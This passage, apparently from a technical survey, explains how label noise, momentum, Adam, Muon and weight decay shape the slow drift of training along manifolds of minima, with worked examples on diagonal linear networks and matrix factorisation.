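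For a general loss, Wang and colleagues prove that SGD with and without momentum have the same slow SDE over T/η² steps. The result holds even if β approaches 1 as η shrinks, as long as 1 − β is of order η^α with α between 0 and 1. It also covers changing learning rates, where the random motion along Γ is proportional to the current rate and the drift is proportional to its square.

The accompanying experiments compare performance and do not measure the drift. When the language model RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned on five tasks, the average accuracies with and without momentum differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. The two methods also performed similarly when training an image classifier on ImageNet with batches of 1,024. Momentum was clearly better with much larger batches, where the best learning rate was also larger. To test whether finite steps caused such an advantage, Wang and colleagues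 trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with smaller steps, taking proportionally more of them and amplifying the noise to keep its total effect unchanged. The advantage of momentum shrank until it was no longer evident.

### How far momentum can speed up the drift

Cowsik and colleagues find that momentum greatly accelerates the drift, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. For label noise they obtain a drift per step of

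−[η₀²δ²/(4(1 − β)²)] ∇_Γ tr H.

This is the drift of plain SGD with a learning rate of η₀/(1 − β), the effective rate, so the two results agree. Cowsik and colleagues keep η₀ fixed and raise β, which raises the effective rate, whereas Wang and colleagues keep the effective rate fixed. With η₀ = 0.001 and β = 0.9, the drift is 100 times as fast as that of plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, and the same as at 0.01.

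The speed-up has a limit because momentum also lengthens the optimiser's memory, which lasts about 1/(1 − β) steps. As β approaches 1, the drift needs fewer steps, in proportion to (1 − β)², while fluctuations across the valley need more steps to settle. Cowsik and colleagues argue that training along Γ is fastest when the two times are equal, which gives

1 − β = Cη₀^(2/3).

The constant C depends on the model, the data and the noise. For a two-layer linear network, C is proportional to the 2/3 power of the noise strength and decreases with more hidden units or more examples.

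Expressed through the effective rate, this is much heavier momentum than Wang and colleagues' theorem allows:

| 1 − β in terms of η₀ | 1 − β in terms of η | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| η₀^(1/3) | η^(1/2) | Within the theorem of Wang and colleagues |
| η₀^(1/2) | η | Limit of the theorem; displacements across the valley begin to oscillate as they decay |
| η₀^(2/3) | η² | Fastest drift according to Cowsik and colleagues |

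Cowsik and colleagues can go beyond the middle row because they let the noise become small before the learning rate does. In that limit the label-noise drift keeps its form. For noise that is correlated between normal directions i and j, heavy momentum also changes the direction of the drift. The inverse Lyapunov operator then divides the correlation by

hᵢ + hⱼ + η₀(hᵢ − hⱼ)²/[2(1 − β)²]

instead of hᵢ + hⱼ, so correlations between directions of very different curvature contribute less.

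Wang and colleagues warn that momentum beyond the middle row usually slows or disrupts training. Their warning is about training as a whole, while Cowsik and colleagues consider parameters that are already near Γ. In the largest test by Cowsik and colleagues, they first trained an image classifier (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10) without label noise until it fitted every training image. They then continued with label noise for a fixed number of passes through the data, using many values of η₀ and β. The values of 1 − β that gave the highest test accuracy, measured after the parameters returned to the valley floor, followed a power of η₀ with a fitted exponent of 0.660, close to 2/3. This agreement supports the theory of drift speed only if faster drift also means better accuracy.

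### A slow equation for Adam

Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square:

mₖ₊₁ = β₁mₖ + (1 − β₁)gₖ

vₖ₊₁ = β₂vₖ + (1 − β₂)gₖ²

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η mₖ₊₁/(√vₖ₊₁ + ε).

The squares, roots and divisions apply to each parameter separately, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are usually large therefore gets a smaller step size. The preconditioner S is the diagonal matrix of these step sizes divided by η, with entries 1/(√v + ε).

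Adam does not return to Γ along the gradient, so analysing it requires a different projection onto Γ. For a fixed S, Adam's path with infinitely small steps obeys dθ/dt = −S∇L(θ). Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) define the preconditioned projection Φ_S(θ) as the point of Γ where the path from θ ends. The projection changes as S changes during training, so the position on Γ alone does not determine the motion. Li, Wen and Lyu therefore track the position Y and the vector v together.

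Under label noise, the joint equations have no random term:

dY/dτ = −(δ²/4) M ∇tr(SH), with S held fixed in the gradient

dv/dτ = c(δ² diag(H) − v).

Here diag(H) is the vector of diagonal entries of H, and M = ∂Φ_S S converts a gradient into a motion along Γ.

The first equation follows from the SGD result if we hold S fixed and rescale the parameters as θ = S^½φ. In the coordinates φ, the preconditioned step is an ordinary gradient step, the Hessian is S^½HS^½, and the noise covariance is S^½ΣS^½. Since Σ = δ²H, the covariance is again δ² times the Hessian, so the noise still has the label-noise form. The drift in φ is then gradient descent on (δ²/4) tr(S^½HS^½), which equals (δ²/4) tr(SH). Converting back to θ gives the equation for Y.

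The version printed by Li, Wen and Lyu has ½ in place of ¼ and an extra factor S in front, and this extra factor would generally push Y off a curved Γ. In the straight valley, if x and y have fixed relative step sizes Sₓ and S_y, direct averaging gives a drift in x of −(η²δ²/4)SₓS_yλ′ per step, which supports the version given here. The drift stops at the same points in both versions.

The theorem requires the constant c = (1 − β₂)/η² to stay fixed as η goes to zero, so 1 − β₂ must shrink in proportion to η². This makes the memory of v, about 1/(1 − β₂) steps, comparable to the timescale of the drift. With a much shorter memory, v would change too fast for the proof, and with a much longer one it would hardly adapt during the drift. A common setting, β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, gives c = 1,000, so v follows the noise almost immediately on the drift's timescale. Li, Wen and Lyu leave other relations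 between β₂ and η to future work, so the theorem's relevance at this setting depends on whether η is small enough for such a large c.

For general noise, the joint equations also contain random motion along Γ, and v relaxes towards the diagonal of Σ. Li, Wen and Lyu prove that these equations describe Adam for T/η² steps after an initial approach to Γ. For any smooth function of the projected position and v, the expected value differs from the prediction by at most a constant times η^0.25, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem for SGD gives no such rate, but the bound for Adam shrinks slowly as η decreases, since η^0.25 is 0.18 at η = 0.001 and 0.1 at η = 0.0001. The proof assumes that Γ is closed and bounded, that the noisy gradients are bounded, and that β₁ is at most some constant below 1, such as 0.9. Under these conditions β₁ has no effect on the slow equation, which agrees with the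 result for momentum.

### Why the square root appears

When Y and v both stop moving, v equals δ² diag(H). With ε = 0, the entries of S are then 1/(δ√Hⱼⱼ). Putting them into the gradient of tr(SH), with S still held fixed, gives

Σⱼ ∇Hⱼⱼ/(δ√Hⱼⱼ) = (2/δ) Σⱼ ∇√Hⱼⱼ.

The sum of the √Hⱼⱼ is tr(Diag(H)^½), where Diag(H) is H with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. The matrix M maps vectors normal to Γ to zero and is invertible on the tangent space, so Adam's drift stops only where tr(Diag(H)^½) has zero slope along Γ.

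If v adapts quickly, the same substitution holds throughout the motion, and tr(Diag(H)^½) never rises. The size of the label noise then cancels, because δ² multiplies the drift but S appears in it twice and is proportional to 1/δ. Doubling the noise therefore leaves the speed of Adam's drift unchanged, while it makes SGD's four times as fast. If v adapts slowly, S reflects the curvature at earlier positions, and tr(Diag(H)^½) can rise temporarily.

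With one training example, the difference between the two optimisers is easy to see. At an exact fit, H = ∇f∇fᵀ, so tr H is the sum of the squared slopes of the output, and tr(Diag(H)^½) is the sum of their absolute values. Li, Wen and Lyu use an elliptical valley to illustrate the effect. Take an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1, tilted by 45 degrees, given by

f = (x + y)²/8 + (y − x)²/2 = 1.

| Point (x, y) | Slopes of f | tr H | tr(Diag(H)^½) |
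|---|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| (0.95, 1.58) | (0, 1.26) | 1.6 | 1.26 |

The first point has the smallest trace of H on the ellipse, and SGD goes there or to the opposite tip. Adam instead reduces tr(Diag(H)^½), which has a local maximum along the ellipse at the first point. Adam therefore moves away from that point, towards one like the second, where the output depends on only one parameter to first order. Rotating the parameter axes would change Adam's destination but not SGD's, because tr(Diag(H)^½) depends on the choice of perpendicular axes, unlike the trace.

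The constant ε determines how strong this effect is. For ε > 0, Adam's quantity becomes

Σⱼ [√Hⱼⱼ − (ε/δ) ln(1 + (δ/ε)√Hⱼⱼ)].

If ε is much larger than every δ√Hⱼⱼ, this is approximately proportional to tr H, and Adam has the same drift as SGD. An earlier analysis cited by Li, Wen and Lyu found the same regulariser for both optimisers, but only when gradients are no larger than ε, which is rare in practice.

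Other ways of setting the step sizes lead to other regularisers. Li, Wen and Lyu define AdamE, which divides by v^ρ instead of √v. It reduces tr(Diag(H)^(1−ρ)), so ρ = 0 gives the trace of H and ρ = ½ gives Adam's regulariser. RMSProp, which is Adam with β₁ = 0, has the same regulariser as Adam. If all parameters shared one step size, based on the average of v, the same calculation would give a multiple of √(tr H), which has the same minima as the trace. The change in where the drift stops therefore comes from differences in step size between parameters. Li, Wen and Lyu found no explicit formula for Shampoo, whose preconditioner also mixes different entries of a weight matrix.

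### Sparse regression and matrix factorisation

Li, Wen and Lyu tested these predictions in two problems, one in which Adam's regulariser should help and one in which it should not. In the first, the true function was linear with 10,000 weights, only 50 of them nonzero, and every input was +1 or −1. The model represented each weight as wⱼ = pⱼ² − qⱼ², with trainable parameters pⱼ and qⱼ. At an exact fit, the diagonal entries of H are 4pⱼ² and 4qⱼ², so

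tr H = 4 Σⱼ (pⱼ² + qⱼ²)

tr(Diag(H)^½) = 2 Σⱼ (|pⱼ| + |qⱼ|).

For given weights, both are smallest when, for every j, pⱼ or qⱼ is zero, and they then equal 4 Σⱼ|wⱼ| and 2 Σⱼ√|wⱼ| respectively. The sum of square roots favours sparse solutions more strongly. For example, one weight of 1 and two weights of ½ have the same sum of absolute values, but the sums of their square roots are 1 and 1.41.

After training with label noise, Adam's test loss fell abruptly towards zero once there were about 420 training examples, while SGD's declined more gradually as the number of examples grew. This fits the prediction, but AdamE showed the same abrupt drop even for a small positive ρ, where its regulariser is almost the same as SGD's. A stronger preference for sparse weights may therefore not be the only reason for the difference.

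The second problem was to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, using linear networks with two or five layers. A low-rank matrix combines only a few independent patterns, which need not correspond to individual parameters. Li, Wen and Lyu cite a proof that, in this problem, reducing tr H roughly amounts to reducing the sum of the matrix's singular values, which favours low rank. Adam's regulariser has no such connection to low rank.

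At both depths, Adam ended with a larger tr H and a smaller tr(Diag(H)^½) than SGD. The training errors were similar, but Adam's test error was higher. Measuring both quantities tests the theory more directly, because it shows that Adam lowered its own regulariser while tr H stayed high.

These results concern Adam with gradient noise over about 1/η² steps. Li, Wen and Lyu contrast them with work by Cattaneo and colleagues, which found that full-batch Adam tends to increase sharpness over shorter periods when β₁ < β₂. The two findings are compatible because the drift needs noise and more time to build up.

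### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the running average of the gradient as UΛVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and the diagonal matrix Λ contains their strengths. It then steps along UVᵀ, which gives all directions the same strength. Work from 2026 explains parts of Muon's behaviour near a minimum but does not derive an equation for the slow motion along Γ.

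In *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, Xie (2026) studies a single minimum where noise is much larger than the gradient. For a 1 × 1 matrix, Muon uses only the sign of the noisy gradient. If the true gradient is g and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average sign is about √(2/π) g/σ. Muon's average step is thus proportional to the gradient, even though each step has a fixed size. For larger matrices and isotropic noise, the average step is a gradient step with learning rate η_M c/σ, where η_M is Muon's learning rate and c depends only on the shape of the matrix.

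Inserting this rate into the drift formula for isotropic noise cancels σ, so the drift speed would not depend on the size of the noise, as with Adam. This is only a rough guide, since Xie's model has no solution manifold. Muon also fluctuates more than SGD with the same average step. For square matrices, the extra variance in one step is between 39% and 57%. Momentum with β = 0.95 reduces the long-run excess to 8% or 9%, but no amount of momentum removes it.

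Noise also affects the earlier phase, in which the model approaches Γ. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that full-batch Muon learns strong and weak patterns in a matrix at the same time. With small batches, the same averaging of signs makes Muon learn the strong patterns first, as gradient descent does. This can change where on Γ the drift begins.

Even without noise, Muon can move to flatter solutions after fitting the data. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 1,600 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them in every step. The largest eigenvalue of H rose until the loss converged, then fell rapidly with Muon but levelled off with Adam and RMSProp. Čović and colleagues do not explain the fall. A possible reason is that Muon's steps do not shrink as the gradient does, so the parameters keep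 moving back and forth across the valley. This movement could push them towards wider parts of the valley, as noise does.

The learning-rate schedule can reverse such comparisons. The same paper reports the adaptive sharpness of larger networks, which is the largest rise in loss within a region scaled to the size of the parameters. With a fixed learning rate, it was lower for Muon (0.82) than for SGD (2.06) or Adam (1.93). When the learning rate decreased during training, it was highest for Muon (0.71).

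### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, and it can move them along Γ much faster than noise does. With strength μ, it changes the parameters by −ημθ per step. For SGD with label noise and weak decay, the combined motion along Γ is −η times the slope of

½μ‖θ‖² + (ηδ²/4) tr H.

Weight decay and the noise-induced drift are comparable in strength only if μ is of order ηδ². On the hyperbola uv = 1, both pull towards the same point, because tr H = u² + v² = ‖θ‖². With η = 0.001 and δ = 1, they are equally strong at μ = 0.0005. At μ = 0.1, weight decay would be 200 times as strong, and we could learn almost nothing about the noise from the path along Γ.

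Weight decay is harder to analyse when combined with Adam. In the common variant AdamW, weight decay acts on the parameters directly, while the gradient passes through the preconditioner. Li, Wen and Lyu's framework does not cover this case, and they leave open how weight decay changes the quantity that Adam reduces.

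## Which solutions does the drift select in models that can be solved?

Under label noise, the drift selects sparse solutions in one solvable model and low-rank solutions in another. Both models are linear in their inputs, but their weights are built from products of trainable parameters, so the curvature varies along Γ. In some other solvable models, the drift changes the parameters without selecting among the functions that fit the data.

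### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network is the model from the sparse regression test of Adam. It predicts z · w for an input z with d entries, where

w = u² − v²

and the squares apply to each entry separately. The trainable parameters are the 2d entries of u and v. At an exact fit, the gradient of output i has entries 2zᵢⱼuⱼ and −2zᵢⱼvⱼ, so

tr H = 4 Σⱼ aⱼ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²),

where aⱼ is the average of zᵢⱼ² over the training examples.

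As in that test, where every aⱼ was 1, the trace for given weights is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero for every j, so that uⱼ² + vⱼ² = |wⱼ|. The exact fit with the smallest trace therefore minimises

Σⱼ aⱼ |wⱼ|,

which is a weighted ℓ₁ norm. (The plain ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values.) Among the weights that fit n examples, this sum always has a minimiser with at most n nonzero entries, however large d is.

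We can follow the drift towards this point almost exactly. If the error on the noisy label is e, one step of SGD on example i multiplies uⱼ by 1 − 2ηezᵢⱼ and vⱼ by 1 + 2ηezᵢⱼ. Their product is therefore multiplied by

1 − 4η²e²zᵢⱼ².

Near Γ the average of e² is about δ², so uⱼvⱼ decays like exp(−4δ²aⱼτ), where τ = η²k is the slow time. Label noise therefore drives uⱼ or vⱼ to zero in every coordinate.

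Noise-free gradient flow keeps uⱼvⱼ constant, so its endpoint depends on the size of the starting parameters. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the exact dependence. If every uⱼ and vⱼ starts at α, the flow ends at the exact fit that minimises

Σⱼ α² q(wⱼ/α²), with q(s) = ∫₀ˢ arcsinh(t/2) dt.

For large α, this is nearly proportional to the sum of the wⱼ², and for very small α, it is nearly proportional to the ℓ₁ norm. In the limit of small steps, label noise replaces α² in coordinate j with α²e^(−4δ²aⱼτ). Training longer with label noise therefore has the same effect as starting noise-free training from smaller parameters.

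This matters because small starting values are hard to use. Woodworth and colleagues show that α must be exponentially small for the solution to get close to the minimum ℓ₁ norm, and parameters that start so close to zero take a long time to grow. With η = 0.001, δ = 1 and aⱼ = 1, label noise lowers the effective α by a factor of 1,000 in about 3.5 million steps, and by another factor of 1,000 in the next 3.5 million.

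### One equation in two unknowns

For a single training example with input (1, 2) and target 2, the exact fits satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Among them, the trace is smallest where the weighted norm |w₁| + 4|w₂| is smallest, which is at w = (2, 0). The weighted norm is 2 there and 4 at (0, 1), the exact fit with the smallest plain ℓ₁ norm. Label noise selects the solution that uses the smaller input because fitting the target through an input of size z takes a weight of 2/z, which adds z² · 2/z = 2z to the weighted norm.

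Suppose all four parameters start at 1 and δ = 1. Gradient flow first leads to a point near (0.4, 0.8), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. The drift then takes over:

| Slow time τ | Steps at η = 0.001 | w₁ | w₂ | tr H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 42.6 |
| 0.25 | 250,000 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 1.87 | 0.06 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 8.0 |

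Most of the fall in the trace comes early, when the products uⱼvⱼ are still large. If we rescale the inputs so that every aⱼ equals 1, label noise minimises the unweighted ℓ₁ norm.

### How many examples reveal a sparse truth?

Suppose the labels come from true weights w* with only κ nonzero entries out of d, where κ is much smaller than d. Li and colleagues prove that label-noise SGD then needs only on the order of κ ln d examples to recover w*, if the inputs are independent Gaussian or ±1 variables. No method can improve on this order. The result holds for arbitrarily large starting parameters, except for a set of starting points with zero volume. For 50 nonzero weights out of 10,000, κ ln d is about 460. In the experiment with these sizes, Li, Wen and Lyu found that fewer than 1,000 examples were enough for both SGD and Adam.

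Gradient descent without noise needs far more examples if it starts in the kernel regime. In this regime, also called the lazy regime, the output gradients ∇fᵢ stay almost constant during training, so the model behaves like a linear function of its parameters. Diagonal networks enter it when α is large, because a small relative change in the parameters is then enough to fit the data. Gradient descent then moves w only in directions spanned by the n training inputs and ends at the exact fit with the smallest ℓ₂ norm.

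With random Gaussian inputs, those n directions contain on average only a fraction n/d of the squared length of w*. Li and colleagues show that the expected squared test error is therefore at least

(1 − n/d) ‖w*‖²

for any schedule of learning rates and any number of steps. With 460 examples and d = 10,000, at least 95% of the error remains. The comparison is between label noise and gradient descent from a large start. From a sufficiently small start, gradient descent also needs only about κ ln d examples, as Woodworth and colleagues point out.

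The proof for label noise has four steps:

1. If the n inputs are linearly independent and no parameter is zero, the exact fits form a smooth manifold of dimension 2d − n, and H has rank n on it.
2. Gradient flow from any point with no zero parameters ends on this manifold.
3. The slow flow along the manifold converges to the smallest value of the trace.
4. The weights with the smallest trace are w*.

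The third step is the hardest. The trace is smallest at points where a parameter is zero, which the manifold excludes, so the flow approaches the manifold's edge without reaching it. Standard arguments that gradient flow avoids saddle points fail there because the flow is not differentiable at the edge. Li and colleagues instead use a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality to show that the flow converges. To rule out convergence to a wrong endpoint, they construct a quantity that would have to increase as the flow nears that endpoint but equals −∞ there.

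The fourth step uses known results on sparse recovery. For ±1 inputs every aⱼ is 1, so minimising the trace is the same as minimising the ℓ₁ norm. For Gaussian inputs the aⱼ differ slightly, so the argument needs more care.

Like the limit theorem behind it, this result gives no values for the learning rate or the number of steps. It also assumes that the labels follow w* exactly before training adds noise to them.

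### Results at finite noise

An earlier theorem does not rely on the limit of small learning rates, but it needs more examples and very strong noise. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies the model w = v², which allows only nonnegative weights, and assumes that every true weight is 0 or 1. It proves that about κ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to recover the weights. If the parameters start at α, the label noise δ must be at least of order α²d². With α = 1 and d = 100, that is of order 10,000, while the true weights are at most 1. The noise at first overwhelms the data and shrinks all the parameters. Training then lowers the learning rate in two stages so that the parameters for the nonzero weights can grow back.

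HaoChen and colleagues also show that isotropic noise fails in this model, even if all the true weights are zero. If n ≤ d/3, the would-be equilibrium density e^(−λL) has an infinite integral with probability at least 0.9, whatever the noise level. The valley of exact fits narrows farther from the origin but has so many dimensions that its volume is still infinite, so the parameters never settle into an equilibrium, as on the hyperbola uv = 1.

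Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, treat moderate noise. They also take w = v² but use a stochastic differential equation in which fresh noise acts on all n labels at once. With a factor of ¼ in the loss and noise strength ρ = ηδ²/n, Itô's rule shows that ln w follows the negative gradient, with respect to w, of

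‖Zw − y‖²/n + ρ Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ,

plus random motion with mean zero. Here Z is the matrix of inputs. This expression is the objective of a weighted Lasso, a standard method for sparse regression that adds an ℓ₁ penalty to the squared error. The penalty has the same origin as stochastic collapse: label noise multiplies each parameter by random factors, which lower its logarithm on average.

In the example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, the Lasso solution is (2 − ρ/2, 0) as long as ρ is below 4. Above 4, the penalty outweighs the data and both weights are zero. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that the same two outcomes occur in general:

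- **Moderate noise.** The weights that should be zero decay to zero exponentially, and the others fluctuate at a distance of order √ρ from their true values.
- **Strong noise.** All the weights decay to zero.

For Gaussian inputs, the thresholds are roughly twice the smallest nonzero true weight and twice the largest. The theorem does not cover noise levels between these thresholds. It also requires a condition on Z that ensures the Lasso finds the correct nonzero entries.

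In an experiment with 40 examples, 100 weights and 4 nonzero true weights, training with label noise recovered the true weights to within about 0.0016, which is the predicted size of the error, √ρ. Neither gradient descent nor SGD recovered them without label noise.

| Work | True weights | Noise and learning rate | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaoChen and colleagues | 0 or 1 | Very strong noise, three learning rates | About κ² random examples |
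| Li and colleagues | Any sign and size | Any fixed noise, one learning rate that tends to zero | About κ ln d random examples |
| Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues | Nonnegative | Moderate noise, continuous time | A condition on Z |

### Why sparsity needs the right kind of shrinkage

Large steps can also shrink the quantities that gradient flow conserves, but they don't necessarily favour sparse solutions. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) analyses gradient descent without label noise in an equivalent diagonal network. Each step multiplies the conserved quantity for weight j by 1 − η²gⱼ², where gⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to wⱼ. These slopes can be largest for exactly the weights that are nonzero in the sparse ground truth. The penalty on these weights then grows fastest, and training can end at a denser solution. Label noise avoids this problem when every aⱼ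 is the same, because it then shrinks all the products uⱼvⱼ at the same rate.

Sanyal and colleagues find a competing effect in the third-order terms of the update, which they call "Drift" but which is distinct from the effective drift along Γ. It builds up while a slope keeps its sign and mostly cancels when the sign alternates. Depending on its direction, this effect can strengthen or reverse the preference for dense solutions. In their comparison, the sparse solutions are sharper, as measured by the largest eigenvalue of H.

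### Matrix factorisation and low rank

In matrix factorisation, the model is a product of weight matrices, M = W_L ⋯ W₁. Training example i measures a weighted sum of the entries of M, with coefficients given by a matrix Aᵢ. When M is large and there are few measurements, many solutions fit them.

With two layers, the trace at an exact fit is

tr H = (1/n) Σᵢ (‖AᵢᵀW₂‖² + ‖W₁Aᵢᵀ‖²),

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Suppose M has m₁ rows and m₂ columns and the entries of the Aᵢ are independent with variance 1. With enough measurements, the trace is then close to

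m₂‖W₂‖² + m₁‖W₁‖² ≥ 2√(m₁m₂) ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ≥ 2√(m₁m₂) ‖M‖₍nuc₎.

The nuclear norm ‖M‖₍nuc₎ is the sum of the singular values of M, which are the strengths of the independent patterns in the matrix. Both inequalities become equalities when each pattern's strength is divided between the two layers in the right proportion, so the smallest trace for a given M is proportional to its nuclear norm. Minimising the nuclear norm favours solutions with few nonzero singular values, just as minimising the ℓ₁ norm of a vector favours few nonzero entries. For example, singular values of (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) have the same sum of squares, but their nuclear norms are 2 and 2.83.

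Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extend this to any depth L ≥ 2. They assume a restricted isometry property: for every matrix of rank one, the average squared measurement equals the sum of its squared entries to within a relative error ε. The smallest trace for a given M is then within a factor of 1 ± ε of

L (m₁m₂)^(1/L) ‖M‖₍nuc₎^(2−2/L).

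This increases with the nuclear norm, so the exact fit with the smallest trace has a nuclear norm at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the smallest possible. The factor is 3 for ε = ½, which Gaussian measurements achieve with high probability once n is of order m₁ + m₂.

If the true m₁ × m₂ matrix has rank r, on the order of r(m₁ + m₂) measurements, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a small relative error. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared entries needs on the order of m₁m₂ measurements. For a 60 × 60 matrix of rank 3, these numbers are 360 and 3,600, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 600 measurements, the fit with the smallest sum of squared entries would still have 83% of the maximum error on average.

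The result depends on the measurements and on which parameters are trainable. If there is only one measurement, the sum of the diagonal entries, and M is symmetric with nonnegative eigenvalues σᵢ, the smallest trace is proportional to

Σᵢ σᵢ^(2−2/L).

The exponent is 1 for two layers but approaches 2 as the depth grows, so the preference for low rank disappears. Gatmiry and colleagues also cite Ding and colleagues, who found the same exponent for deep networks with diagonal weight matrices. With full matrices, the preference remains at every depth because the trace also includes curvature with respect to the off-diagonal entries, even where those entries are zero.

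These theorems describe the point with the smallest trace but do not prove that training reaches it. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this experimentally with 60 × 60 matrices of rank 3, 600 measurements, and networks of 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers. Under label noise, the trace and the nuclear norm fell together, the nuclear norm approached the smallest possible value, which they computed separately, and the test loss fell sharply. Minibatch SGD without label noise ended with a much larger test loss, though it sometimes improved after sudden spikes in the training loss.

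### Leaving the kernel regime in a two-layer network

A fully connected two-layer linear network shows that label noise can change how a network represents a function without selecting a better function. Its output is f = b · Wx, where neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ, the i-th row of W, and output weight bᵢ. If the error on the noisy label is e, one SGD step changes ‖wᵢ‖² − bᵢ² by exactly

−η²e² [(wᵢ · x)² − bᵢ²‖x‖²].

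In a wide network with standard starting values, the output weights are small and the bracket is usually positive. Label noise keeps e from vanishing, so the incoming weights shrink.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, use this to show that training leaves the kernel regime. They define the regime as the period in which every neuron stays within 1/√m of its starting weights, where m is the number of neurons. With high probability, all the neurons have left it after

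384 √(log m) / (η²δ²√m)

steps. This is a modest departure. For 10,000 neurons, each with incoming weights of length about 1, the threshold is a change of 1%.

The analysis of the later stages uses simplified models. Zhang and colleagues show that the weights shrink almost to zero within 1/η² steps when the output weights are replaced by a random process that jumps between three fixed values. They then analyze gradient descent without noise, starting from small weights, and show that the neurons align with the true direction before the network converges. Simulations with label noise throughout showed the same sequence.

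The trace of H explains the alignment without switching off the noise. At an exact fit it equals

(1/n) Σᵢ (‖Wxᵢ‖² + ‖b‖²‖xᵢ‖²).

Since yᵢ = b · Wxᵢ, the length of Wxᵢ is at least |yᵢ|/‖b‖, with equality only if Wxᵢ is parallel to b. At the smallest trace, the neurons therefore respond to the training inputs in fixed proportions. The smallest trace is twice the square root of the product of the average yᵢ² and the average ‖xᵢ‖², which is the same for every linear function that fits the data. If several such functions exist, minimising the trace does not select one. In the diagonal network, by contrast, the smallest trace depends on w.

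Zhang and colleagues also trained wide convolutional networks on 64 CIFAR-10 images. Without label noise, the loss followed that of a linear approximation to the network, as expected in the kernel regime. With label noise, the loss no longer followed that of the approximation, and the first-layer weights shrank.

### Weak signals

Label noise can also improve learning when training never comes close to Γ. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a classification problem in which each input has two parts. One is a fixed vector μ multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, and the other is random noise unrelated to the label. In high dimensions, a network can fit the training labels by memorising the random parts.

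The model is a two-layer convolutional network with squared ReLU activations and logistic loss. Huang and colleagues prove that if μ is weak enough compared with the random part, gradient descent fits the training data but has a test error of at least 0.24. If each training label instead flips with a small probability p at every step, the test error is at most 2e^(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, which is very small when d is much larger than n².

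At first, the network's responses to the signal and to the random parts both grow exponentially. The response to the random parts, which is memorisation, stops growing once the updates from an example's flipped labels cancel, on average, those from its correct labels. With p = 0.1, this happens when the network gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. The response to the signal keeps growing because all the examples share the signal, so the effects of individual flips on this response largely average out.

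This is not drift along a solution manifold, because the training loss stays well above zero, at about 0.5 in one experiment. Label flips also change the average gradient of the logistic loss, whereas symmetric label noise leaves the average gradient of the square loss unchanged. The average gradient is enough to limit memorisation here, so the limit does not depend on fluctuations across a valley.

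### A network that stops at the nearest solution

Without label noise, SGD with small steps can end at the solution nearest its starting point. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. A student network learns from the exact outputs of a teacher network of the same kind, with a new random example at every step.

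Rotating the student's hidden units into one another leaves its output unchanged, so the solutions form a continuous set. With six student units and three teacher units, this set has 12 dimensions. In the limit of many inputs and small steps, SGD follows gradient flow on the average loss. Bocchi and colleagues identify a conserved quantity that determines the endpoint of this flow. If the teacher has one unit, this quantity is the set of ratios between the student units' overlaps with the teacher unit. For example, two student units that start with overlaps of 0.01 and 0.02 keep the ratio 1:2 throughout training. Numerical solutions with six student units and three teacher units agreed with the predicted endpoint.

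The analysis covers about 1/η steps, too few for a drift of size η² per step to matter, and the gradient noise vanishes at the solutions. Even with more time and label noise, the trace of H would not determine which solution is selected, because it is the same at every solution. A rotation of the parameters that leaves the loss unchanged also preserves the eigenvalues of H. On the hyperbola uv = 1, the symmetry instead stretches one parameter and shrinks the other, which changes the trace.

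The theory of the slow SDE also doesn't apply directly when the student has more units than the teacher. Bocchi and colleagues find that H then has eigenvalue zero in some directions that leave the solution set, which violates the Morse–Bott property. There are 29,991 such directions with 10,000 inputs, six student units and three teacher units.

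## Can oscillation without randomness produce the same drift?

Oscillation without randomness can produce the same kind of drift, because the averaging argument only requires the displacement from Γ to have zero mean and nonzero mean square. Gradient descent without noise oscillates this way when the step size is too large for the steepest direction, since each step then overshoots to the other side of Γ. This drift also leads to flatter solutions, but it reduces the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, λ₁, instead of its trace, and it often stops before reaching the flattest solution.

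### Overshooting in a straight valley

In the valley L = ½λ(x)y², each step of noise-free gradient descent multiplies y by 1 − ηλ(x) and changes x by −(η/2)λ′(x)y². If ηλ = 2, y changes sign at every step but keeps its size, so x keeps moving towards the wider part of the valley. The oscillations in y grow if ηλ is above 2 and shrink if it is below.

With λ = 1 + x² and η = 1.5, the swings are unstable where λ is above 2/η ≈ 1.33. A run that starts at x = 0.7 and y = 0.1 goes as follows:

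| Step | x | y | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
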